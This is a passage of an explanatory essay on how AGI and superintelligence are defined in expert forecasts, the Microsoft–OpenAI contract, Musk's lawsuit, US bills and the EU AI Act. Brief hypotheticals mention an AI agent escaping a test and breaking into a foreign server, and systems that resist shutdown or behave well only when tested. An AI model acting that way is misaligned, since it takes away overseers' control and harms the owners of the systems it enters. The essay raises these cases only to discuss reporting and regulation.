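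The meaning of "HLMI" has also changed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median expert gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' latest date, 2042, is in the same range, but AI Impacts asks about machines that do *every* task *better and more cheaply* than humans. The samples differ, but if they are at all comparable, experts now expect a much harder milestone at about the same time as they expected the easier one over a decade ago.

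### Metaculus's two versions of general AI

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two popular questions about when the first general AI will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". One is about a "weakly general" system, and the other leaves out "weakly". Each question sets four conditions, and a single system has to meet all of them.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
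|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and common sense | Score at least 90% on sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large question-and-answer test |
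| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Put together a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
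| Forecast on 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The dates are just over four years apart. The most likely reason is the Ferrari condition, since it is the only one of the eight that requires a robot. This comparison is less controlled than AI Impacts' because Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, but both dates come from forecasters on the same site on the same day.

Neither set of conditions covers jobs, long projects or learning that continues after training. Both forecasts could therefore come true without anyone having built what OpenAI's Charter describes. A system could also take over most office work and still be unable to assemble the car.

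The "weakly general" date also depends on more than a system's ability. Forecasters place even this weak version of AGI in 2028, which may seem odd to people who think AGI arrived with GPT-4. But the question requires a system trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, and companies train their models on huge quantities of internet text, where such exams are easy to find. Someone would have to build a suitable system, run all four tests on it and announce the results, with little commercial reason to do so. Forecasters who expect a long wait may doubt that anyone will do this, even if they have no doubts about the technology.

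### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute gets a much later date from its regular surveys of a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have exceptional records of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

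Under the panel's definition, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This doesn't require a robot, but the experts' date is still about 18 years later than Metaculus's date for a system that has to build a model car. Part of the difference may be that the forecasters are different people. But "every occupation" is also very demanding, because a system that beat nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it were only average at diplomacy.

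The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, assuming it happened, named 2050 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that AGI would have arrived. Someone who gave exactly those two answers would think AGI had a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), and their overall chance would reach 50% only some years later. A headline such as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out both the definition and the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100.

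The panel's question is whether most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, so they are predicting a vote. This avoids having to write an exact test, but the results are easy to misread. The comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, discuss an example. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI in 2030 most resembled the "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected its report after readers objected.

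Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. Another is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Both answer "23%", but only the first thinks a clear case of rapid progress is possible.

### Forecasting something other than AGI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly avoids predicting when "AGI" will arrive. Its main forecast is for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Later milestones include an AI that could also replace the company's researchers, one that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally superintelligence.

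An automated coder is easier to picture than AGI because it involves one kind of work at one kind of employer. The group cares about it because an AI that writes all of an AI company's code might speed up the research that leads to the later milestones. But an automated coder needn't be able to teach a class or negotiate a contract, so its forecast date would be too early for AGI under most definitions. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm its arrival, because a company could have one and still keep its programmers.

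Others describe a whole state of the world. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* covers a study that asked 69 economists about scenarios for 2030. On average, they gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress, in which AI runs partly autonomous laboratories, writes high-quality novels and completes complex projects with oversight. They gave 14% to "rapid" progress, in which AI does years of research in days and can act with the independence of a chief executive. Respondents know what they are being asked to imagine, but if AI in 2030 does years of research in days and still can't write a high-quality novel, someone will have to decide which scenario came true.

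### A month's work or a year's work

Two people who agree completely about the future of AI will still give different dates for AGI if they define it differently. Suppose both measure AI by the longest task it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need, and both expect this length to double every four months. One says AGI arrives when AI can do a task that takes a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, while the other requires a year of work, or 2,000 hours.

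A work-year is 12 times as long as a work-month, so AI needs a little over three and a half doublings to get from one to the other:

$$4 \times \log_2\left(\frac{2000}{167}\right) \approx 4 \times 3.58 \approx 14.3 \text{ months}$$

Their dates will be 14 months apart, however long the tasks are that AI can do today.

Suppose they also disagree about the pace, with one expecting the length of tasks AI can do to double every four months and the other every seven. If AI can do 16-hour tasks at the start, the waiting times are as follows.

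| Threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 14 months | 24 months |
| One work-year | 28 months | 49 months |

An optimist who uses the easier definition expects AGI in 14 months, and a pessimist who uses the harder one expects it in 49, a difference of 35 months. If the pessimist adopts the easier definition, the difference shrinks to 10 months, which suggests that the definition accounted for 25 of the 35. If the optimist adopts the harder definition instead, the difference shrinks only to 21 months, which suggests that the definition accounted for 14. The two results differ because the pessimist expects slower progress, and therefore a longer wait between the two thresholds. This means we can't divide the disagreement neatly into a part about words and a part about AI, but the two forecasters can still find out exactly where they disagree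 if each gives a forecast for both definitions.

The example is too simple because it treats the ability to do a month's work as something AI either has or lacks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged how AI handled over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They found similarly gradual improvement across many tasks and little evidence of sudden jumps.

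When AI's success rate rises gradually, the forecast date depends on the success rate and quality a definition requires, as well as on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time if recent trends continue, but their standard is work of "minimally sufficient quality". On the same trend, AI would take longer to reach 99.9% reliability or to produce work better than a good professional's.

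### One median for two definitions

Surveys often report the median answer, which can be misleading if respondents have different definitions in mind. Suppose five people think AGI means software that can do most office work, and they expect it in 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031. Another five think it must also do every physical job, and they expect it in 2050, 2055, 2060, 2065 and 2070. The two groups' medians are 2029 and 2060.

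If a pollster asks all ten when AGI will arrive without defining it, the median answer is around the end of 2040, halfway between 2031 and 2050. Nobody gave a date within nine years of that, and it is not a forecast for either the office software or the machine that does everything.

The pooled median is also unstable. If one more person joins the first group, it falls to 2031, and if that person joins the second group instead, it rises to 2050. That is a difference of 19 years, although nobody has changed their mind about the technology. If the easier definition became more popular between two polls, the median could fall sharply and look like a response to faster progress.

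In a less extreme, real case, Adamczewski combined the answers to AI Impacts' two questions, giving them equal weight, and got 2073. When he used the survey's original method in his own code, the separate dates were 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations. He also changed how the individual curves were combined, but says this makes little difference to the two separate dates. He defends combining the answers by arguing that the questions are two versions of one question, and that publishing two dates lets people quote whichever they prefer.

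Pooling makes sense if Adamczewski is right that both groups were predicting the same event, since each version of the question may have pushed answers in a different direction. If the groups had different events in mind, 2073 is no more meaningful than 2040 in the imaginary poll. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. He advises against reporting any single year and prefers to say that full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

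### What remains when the wording is the same

Forecasts differ widely even when everyone answers the same question. Researchers asked in 2023 when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years. The middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 years to 50, or from 2030 to 2073. Asking about occupations instead raised the median to 70 years. For these researchers, that 50-year increase was slightly larger than the 43-year range in the middle 70% of answers about HLMI.

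Respondents didn't seem to realise how far apart their forecasts were. AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much".

Not all of that spread reflects different views about progress, because some people interpret the same definition differently and the form of the question also affects the answers. On the combined curve, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away for respondents who gave a year for each probability and 34 years away for those who gave a probability for each year. Both groups read the same definition and were assigned at random, so the 17-year difference shows how loosely people hold these forecasts, not a disagreement about what HLMI means or how fast AI is advancing.

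Researchers can disagree about whether AGI already exists even when they are given the same definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews defined AGI for 103 researchers as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of these researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% said it could never be built. The sample is small, and some of the researchers may still have been disagreeing about words, since "a wide range" leaves room for interpretation.

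Questions about one concrete achievement leave less room for differing definitions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, which published the study, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Both groups may be unsure what counts as Nobel-level, but that can hardly explain a gap of 52 percentage points. Anthropic's staff see more of what the newest models can do, and they have reasons to believe in their employer's product.

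Specialists also disagree. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what might happen once AI does AI research. The researchers used terms such as "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" in fairly similar ways but disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

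In the same study, forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they considered a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These were presumably the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. If so, the two groups mostly agree about what such an AI would lead to but disagree about whether anyone will build it soon. Sacher and colleagues found something similar about jobs. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

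## What happens when AGI is written into a contract or a law?

Forecasters can publish dates for AGI using different definitions, but two companies whose payments depend on AGI need a single answer about whether it has arrived, and so does a regulator deciding whether a firm may release a product. Any agreement that depends on AGI has to settle who decides that it has arrived, what evidence they use and what changes as a result.

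### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said it needed a lot of money and could raise it by building a product, but that doing so would change the company's focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", mainly through Microsoft. The next year it gave Microsoft exclusive rights to its models. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said this licence would expire once it achieved AGI.

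The limit suited OpenAI's mission, because a company that had promised to make AGI benefit everyone could hardly sell exclusive rights to it in advance. But the limit also meant that a very valuable licence could end once AGI was reached, and nobody knew how to tell when that had happened.

The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the wording of OpenAI's Charter, except that "systems" has become "a system". The change could matter because a collection of narrow programs might count as "systems", but it would be harder to argue that they were one system. A judge would also have to decide how to measure "most" work, and whether a system outperforms humans at a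 job if no employer has tried it there.

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI, according to a report by the news site The Information quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

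The way OpenAI raised money helps explain the test. In its court answer to Musk, OpenAI (2025) describes the "capped-profit" company it set up in 2019. Investors could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and any profits beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Under the 2023 test, Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay the early investors the full returns they were due.

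That is a reasonable bargain between a company and its investors, but it has little to do with intelligence. A narrow program that set the price of online advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do any office job might earn much less if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The test is also harder to apply than it looks. It concerns profits that a company's systems are *able* to make, not just profits already made, so someone has to forecast them. The reported wording doesn't mention a time limit. A product that earned $5 billion a year would reach the total in 20 years, and OpenAI and Microsoft could easily disagree after the first year about whether it would last that long.

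*OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI had an incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had an incentive to make that difficult. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and saying "bye". In his scenario, the investors can't sue because they agreed to this.

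### An expert panel, then fixed dates

In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that seeks profit but also has a stated public purpose. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI would have lost as much as $10 billion if it hadn't finished the change by the end of the year. This put Microsoft in a strong position when the two companies renegotiated. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new corporation and several changes to the AGI clause, which OpenAI (2025) listed when it announced the deal.

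The main change was that OpenAI could no longer decide by itself whether it had achieved AGI, because an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. The companies replaced these terms six months later, in an agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April.

| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
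| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | Mostly on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | On any company's cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Through 2030, whatever the technology achieves, up to a total cap |

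The October terms reduced what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI declared AGI. Under the earlier arrangement, Microsoft could have immediately lost access to OpenAI's best technology. Now it would keep the models and products until 2032 and lose only its exclusivity, its access to new research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't name the panel's members, say who would choose them or explain what evidence they would consider. The panel could verify a declaration, but nothing in the announcement allowed it to make one, so AGI could have existed for years without affecting the contract if OpenAI had chosen not to declare it.

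The companies also included a rule based on computing power, which they could measure before a system existed. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to limits on computing power well above what developers used to train the leading models of the time.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft's summary of the new terms didn't contain the word "AGI". It described the revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. The strongest confirmation came in September, when Greg Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract.

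A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers might have asked whether Brockman's welcome to the AGI era counted as declaring AGI, because OpenAI's revenue payments would have depended on the answer. By September, he could talk loosely about AGI without affecting either company's rights.

### Musk's attempt to have a court decide

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued it in early 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its founding purpose in order to make money for Microsoft. The AGI clause gave him a second argument, that Microsoft had no right to GPT-4 if the model was already AGI.

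In a passage of his complaint quoted by Siegler, Musk called GPT-4 "an A.G.I. algorithm" and said it therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. His evidence included *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of AGI. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence".

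Citing Microsoft's researchers was clever, but they had used a psychological definition of intelligence, whereas the contract was about economically valuable work. GPT-4 couldn't outperform humans at most of that work in 2024. The researchers' words "early" and "incomplete" also don't help a court that has to choose between yes and no. Google DeepMind's label for the chatbots of the time, "Emerging AGI", has the same problem, because a judge could read it as a kind of AGI or as something that hasn't yet become AGI.

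Musk dropped the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. He sued again in federal court that August. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024) reproduces the part of the new complaint that dealt with AGI. Musk asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void. If the court found the licence valid, he wanted it to rule that GPT-4, two later versions and OpenAI's "other next generation" language models were AGI and so weren't covered by the licence. OpenAI denied that the models were AGI.

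OpenAI's April 2025 answer describes AGI in two ways. The opening paragraph calls it artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", without saying at what. Read literally, that would include the chess computer Deep Blue. A later paragraph describes "highly advanced" systems that are generally smarter than humans and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. This description combines the Charter's definition with the one on OpenAI's vision page and replaces "highly autonomous" with "highly advanced". Lawyers wrote these sentences to introduce a story about the company's founding, so the sentences aren't good evidence of what the contract meant. But a judge who wanted to know what OpenAI meant by AGI would have found several definitions in the company's own documents.

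No judge had to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk and his fellow plaintiffs had made 26 claims. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial on the core claims and proposed to put the rest on hold. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists the claims in the case as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of misusing money given for a charitable purpose and of profiting unfairly, and a court could rule on both accusations without defining AGI.

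In January 2026 the judge sent the case to trial. She left the jury to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties, but rejected the claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk was seeking up to $134 billion, GeekWire reported.

AGI still came up at the trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that he hadn't opposed a for-profit arm as long as its profits were limited and it ceased to exist once AGI was "figured out". If that was the founders' understanding, both a licence and the existence of a whole company depended on AGI. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* observed that even AI experts struggle to define the term, let alone jurors. Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical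 case" and stopped both sides from detailing the risks of AGI, because the question was whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they didn't rule on the merits of his complaint, Fortune (2026) reports. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The cut-off dates for the three counts ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk said he would appeal. His company xAI was pursuing a separate appeal in July, in a case accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

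Musk originally asked a court to declare GPT-4 an AGI, but his suit ended without a ruling on what AGI is. A successful appeal might revive his claims about the charity. It would probably not produce a ruling on AGI, because the companies have now rewritten the licence that made the question matter.

### Bills, a petition and an accord

American lawmakers have begun to use these terms too. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily acquire, several features: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and it might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control.

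Matching humans in most domains is close to Google DeepMind's definition of *AGI*. The senators' definition of superintelligence therefore requires much less capability than Bostrom's or that of most AI companies, although the requirement about escaping control narrows it.

The bill's main duties apply to developers of "advanced" systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). These developers would have to submit their systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. A company couldn't escape testing by arguing that its model wasn't superintelligent, because the requirement depends on the amount of computation used in training, not on the bill's definition of superintelligence. Officials in the programme would also study whether AI might reach superintelligence and advise Congress on what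 to do about it. Their advice would suffer if they disagreed about what the word means.

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, also treats AGI as a subject for study. It requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which must consider, among other things, what technologies could lead to AGI and what America's adversaries are doing in this area. The committee's work has set dates that don't depend on anyone declaring that AGI exists. Its members can examine several possible meanings of the term, which is more useful for military planning than relying on one.

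A ban can't avoid the problem so easily. An inspector enforcing the Sanders–Casar bill could test in a laboratory whether a system resists shutdown, although a system that behaves well in a test may not do so elsewhere. To apply the bill's other condition, that the system can surpass human thinking, the inspector would have to settle all the choices that make general intelligence hard to define.

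The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there was both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signatories don't say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough.

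Those gaps matter less in a petition than they would in a statute, because a petition isn't legally enforceable. The short text attracted signatures from people who agree on little else, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They might not have signed a much longer text that named a regulator and set a pass mark.

But even a better-worded law based on the statement would have to apply before superintelligence exists, because it would ban *developing* it. Regulators would have to predict what a system could do before its training had finished, or choose an earlier warning sign and ban that instead.

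President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't ban anything. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

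Trump's order to federal agencies uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI. If the accord does the same, it covers the companies' current products, and an auditor can start work without deciding whether any of them is superintelligent. If the term refers to future systems, a company could say its duties haven't begun. An auditor would need to know which meaning applied, but a company that rejected the auditor's answer would face embarrassment but no fine.

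### Two names for one dialogue

Four days before the accord, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The United States said both governments had agreed to that term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but in its own statement, reported by Reuters and The Express Tribune, it used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

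"Super intelligence" and AI mean the same thing if the first is just Washington's new word for the second. But if American officials mean systems far beyond human ability, they may come prepared to discuss losing control of them, while their Chinese counterparts prepare to discuss chips or chatbots. An agenda can resolve that mismatch. The governments don't need a shared definition to meet, and arguing about one first might have kept them from meeting at all.

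The incident channel needs more precision. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a server in Shanghai. The officials on duty have to know whether they promised to report this kind of event. A list of reportable events, such as an AI system entering another country's computers without permission, would help them more than a definition of superintelligence, since a system can do serious damage without being superintelligent.

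### Europe counts calculations instead

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the most capable models but doesn't use AGI or superintelligence as a criterion. It applies to "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of different tasks. They don't have to match a human at any of these tasks, so even mediocre language models can qualify.

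The phrase is still vague, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added a rough guide in 2025. A model generally counts if its developer used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with that many calculations that can only transcribe speech wouldn't count, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

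Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For language models, researchers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

- **C** is the number of calculations used in training.
- **N** is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
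- **D** is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. A text that the model goes through twice counts twice.

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 200 billion × 8 trillion, or 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. With 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the stricter rules would apply.

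The developer then has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the serious risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers that break the rules can face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Counting the calculations used to train a model avoids most of the arguments about AGI, because the count doesn't depend on whether the model is compared with an average adult or a Nobel laureate, or on how anyone weights ten mental abilities. A company can estimate the count before training begins, so it knows which rules it will have to follow, and regulators can act before a system reaches the public. The count is also a reasonably good rough guide to ability, because developers have usually needed more computing power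 to train more capable general models.

But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer calculations, so a model below the threshold today may be better than one that was above it a few years ago. A small model can also learn by imitating the answers of a larger one. Both changes make a fixed threshold less reliable over time.

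The count also ignores most of what happens after training. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another, although the number of calculations used to train it was the same. A thousand copies of a model working together as agents could be far more dangerous than one copy answering questions, but both fall on the same side of the threshold.

The AI Act accounts for some of this. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can put a model in the stricter category even if the model's training fell below the threshold. When deciding whether a model belongs in that category, the Commission considers benchmark results, how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is, what tools it can use and how many people use it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission has to decide whether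 the developer is right.

Several of these criteria, especially autonomy and the ability to learn, also appear in definitions of AGI, so the EU still faces some of the same hard questions. It uses a numerical threshold to decide most cases and has given one institution the job of deciding the rest.

### When loose wording is enough

| Text | What sets it off | Who decides | Evidence | What follows |
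|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI terms, October 2025 | AGI | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not announced | Exclusive rights and revenue payments end |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ training calculations | US Department of Energy | Computing power used | Compulsory tests before release |
| US defence act for 2026 | Dates set by Congress | No decision about AGI needed | Forecasts and research | Advice on military policy |
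| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Plans to develop superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support needed to lift the ban | A ban, if governments agree |
| White House accord | The companies' signatures | The companies, with outside auditors | Checks on internal controls | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act, stricter rules | More than 10²⁵ training calculations, or a decision by the Commission | European Commission | Computing power, tests, autonomy and number of users | Safety duties, backed by fines |

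Diplomats sometimes leave a phrase vague on purpose so that both sides can sign, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. The history of the Microsoft clause suggests that this can work in business too. In 2019 AGI seemed distant, and Microsoft and OpenAI might have spent months negotiating a precise definition for a situation that never arose. Instead, they left the term vague and went ahead with the partnership. OpenAI never formally declared AGI in the nearly seven years before they abandoned the clause.

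Loose wording can also be harder to get around. A company that knows the limit is 10²⁵ calculations can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴, but it can't be sure of staying just below a standard such as "high-impact capabilities". Many laws rely on loose standards. Drivers, for example, have to take reasonable care, but no one has defined exactly what that means on every road and in all weather.

Judges have decided thousands of cases about careless driving, so a lawyer can usually predict how the next one will turn out. But no court has decided whether a system is AGI, and the experts a court would call disagree about what to measure. If a company faced a large fine for building AGI without permission, it could find respected scientists to testify that its system didn't qualify. It could also argue, with some justification, that it couldn't have known beforehand that it was breaking the law.

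A vague term in a contract causes more problems as the event it describes gets closer. OpenAI and Microsoft's agreements relied on a phrase in 2019, a sum of money in 2023, an expert panel in 2025, and mostly fixed dates in 2026. The companies had excellent lawyers, detailed knowledge of the technology and billions of dollars at stake, and they still found it easier to remove AGI from the main terms than to agree on a test for it. They may have had other reasons, since the same deal let OpenAI sell through other clouds and ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. But Microsoft said it wanted "greater predictability", which a date provides much better than AGI does.

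Governments can't always use dates the way OpenAI and Microsoft did. The companies mainly had to divide up money, and 2030 works as well as any other end date for that. A safety rule that took effect in 2030 would come too late if a dangerous system appeared in 2028, and would burden harmless products if no dangerous system had appeared by 2030. Such a rule has to depend on some feature of the technology, even if that feature is only a rough proxy for danger.

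A loose term therefore does little harm in a petition, a research programme or an invitation to talks, where the worst result is usually confusion. When someone could lose money or a licence over the term, the text also needs a named body to decide whether it applies, evidence for that body to use and a way to challenge its decision. The AI Act has all three. The October 2025 terms had a panel to decide, but the companies never said publicly what evidence would persuade it.

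## Should AGI be kept as a goal, and what could replace it?

OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI clause in their contract with dates. Researchers can't replace a goal with a date, because they need to know what to build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term "AGI" doesn't specify that either. They argue that aiming for AGI makes AI research worse, without claiming that AGI is impossible or too dangerous. They describe six problems, which they call traps.

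### Six traps for researchers

The first trap is the illusion of consensus that a familiar word creates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, described an example to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. The moderator of a panel had defined AGI as AI that could do absolutely everything the best human experts can do. Members of the panel predicted AGI within five years, but also predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten. When Cotra asked some of them about the tension, they backed off, wondered what AGI really meant, and said we kind of have it already.

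Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disagreement about AGI, but would like it to be treated as openly as disagreement about fairness in AI. Researchers who study fairness now accept that some mathematical definitions of it are incompatible, and that choosing one means choosing between values.

A vague goal also makes bad science harder to spot. One research team reported that a model could link specific objects with their more general visual context, and called this evidence of "imagination" without showing that it had much to do with human imagination. Researchers also often present exploratory work as if it had confirmed a prediction. Someone who tries twenty changes to a model and reports the one that raised its score is exploring. To confirm that the change works, they would have to predict the improvement and then test it again. If they call the result a step towards AGI, readers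 can't tell which prediction it was supposed to confirm.

The third trap is presenting a choice of values as a technical matter. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence. The word "intelligence", like "health", expresses approval, so anyone who defines it is deciding which abilities are worth having.

Luck and money can also shape a field's goals, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the goal lottery. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, while the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems. Neural networks revived partly because chips that do many calculations at once happened to suit them. OpenAI's definition of AGI is another example, since it is based on economic value and so reflects what is profitable. So is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring researchers attention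 even when they predict little about real use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that even Chollet's ARC puzzles do more good than harm, because the news coverage encourages developers to chase the score. The headlines about Astra's 99.9% were much like the coverage they worried about.

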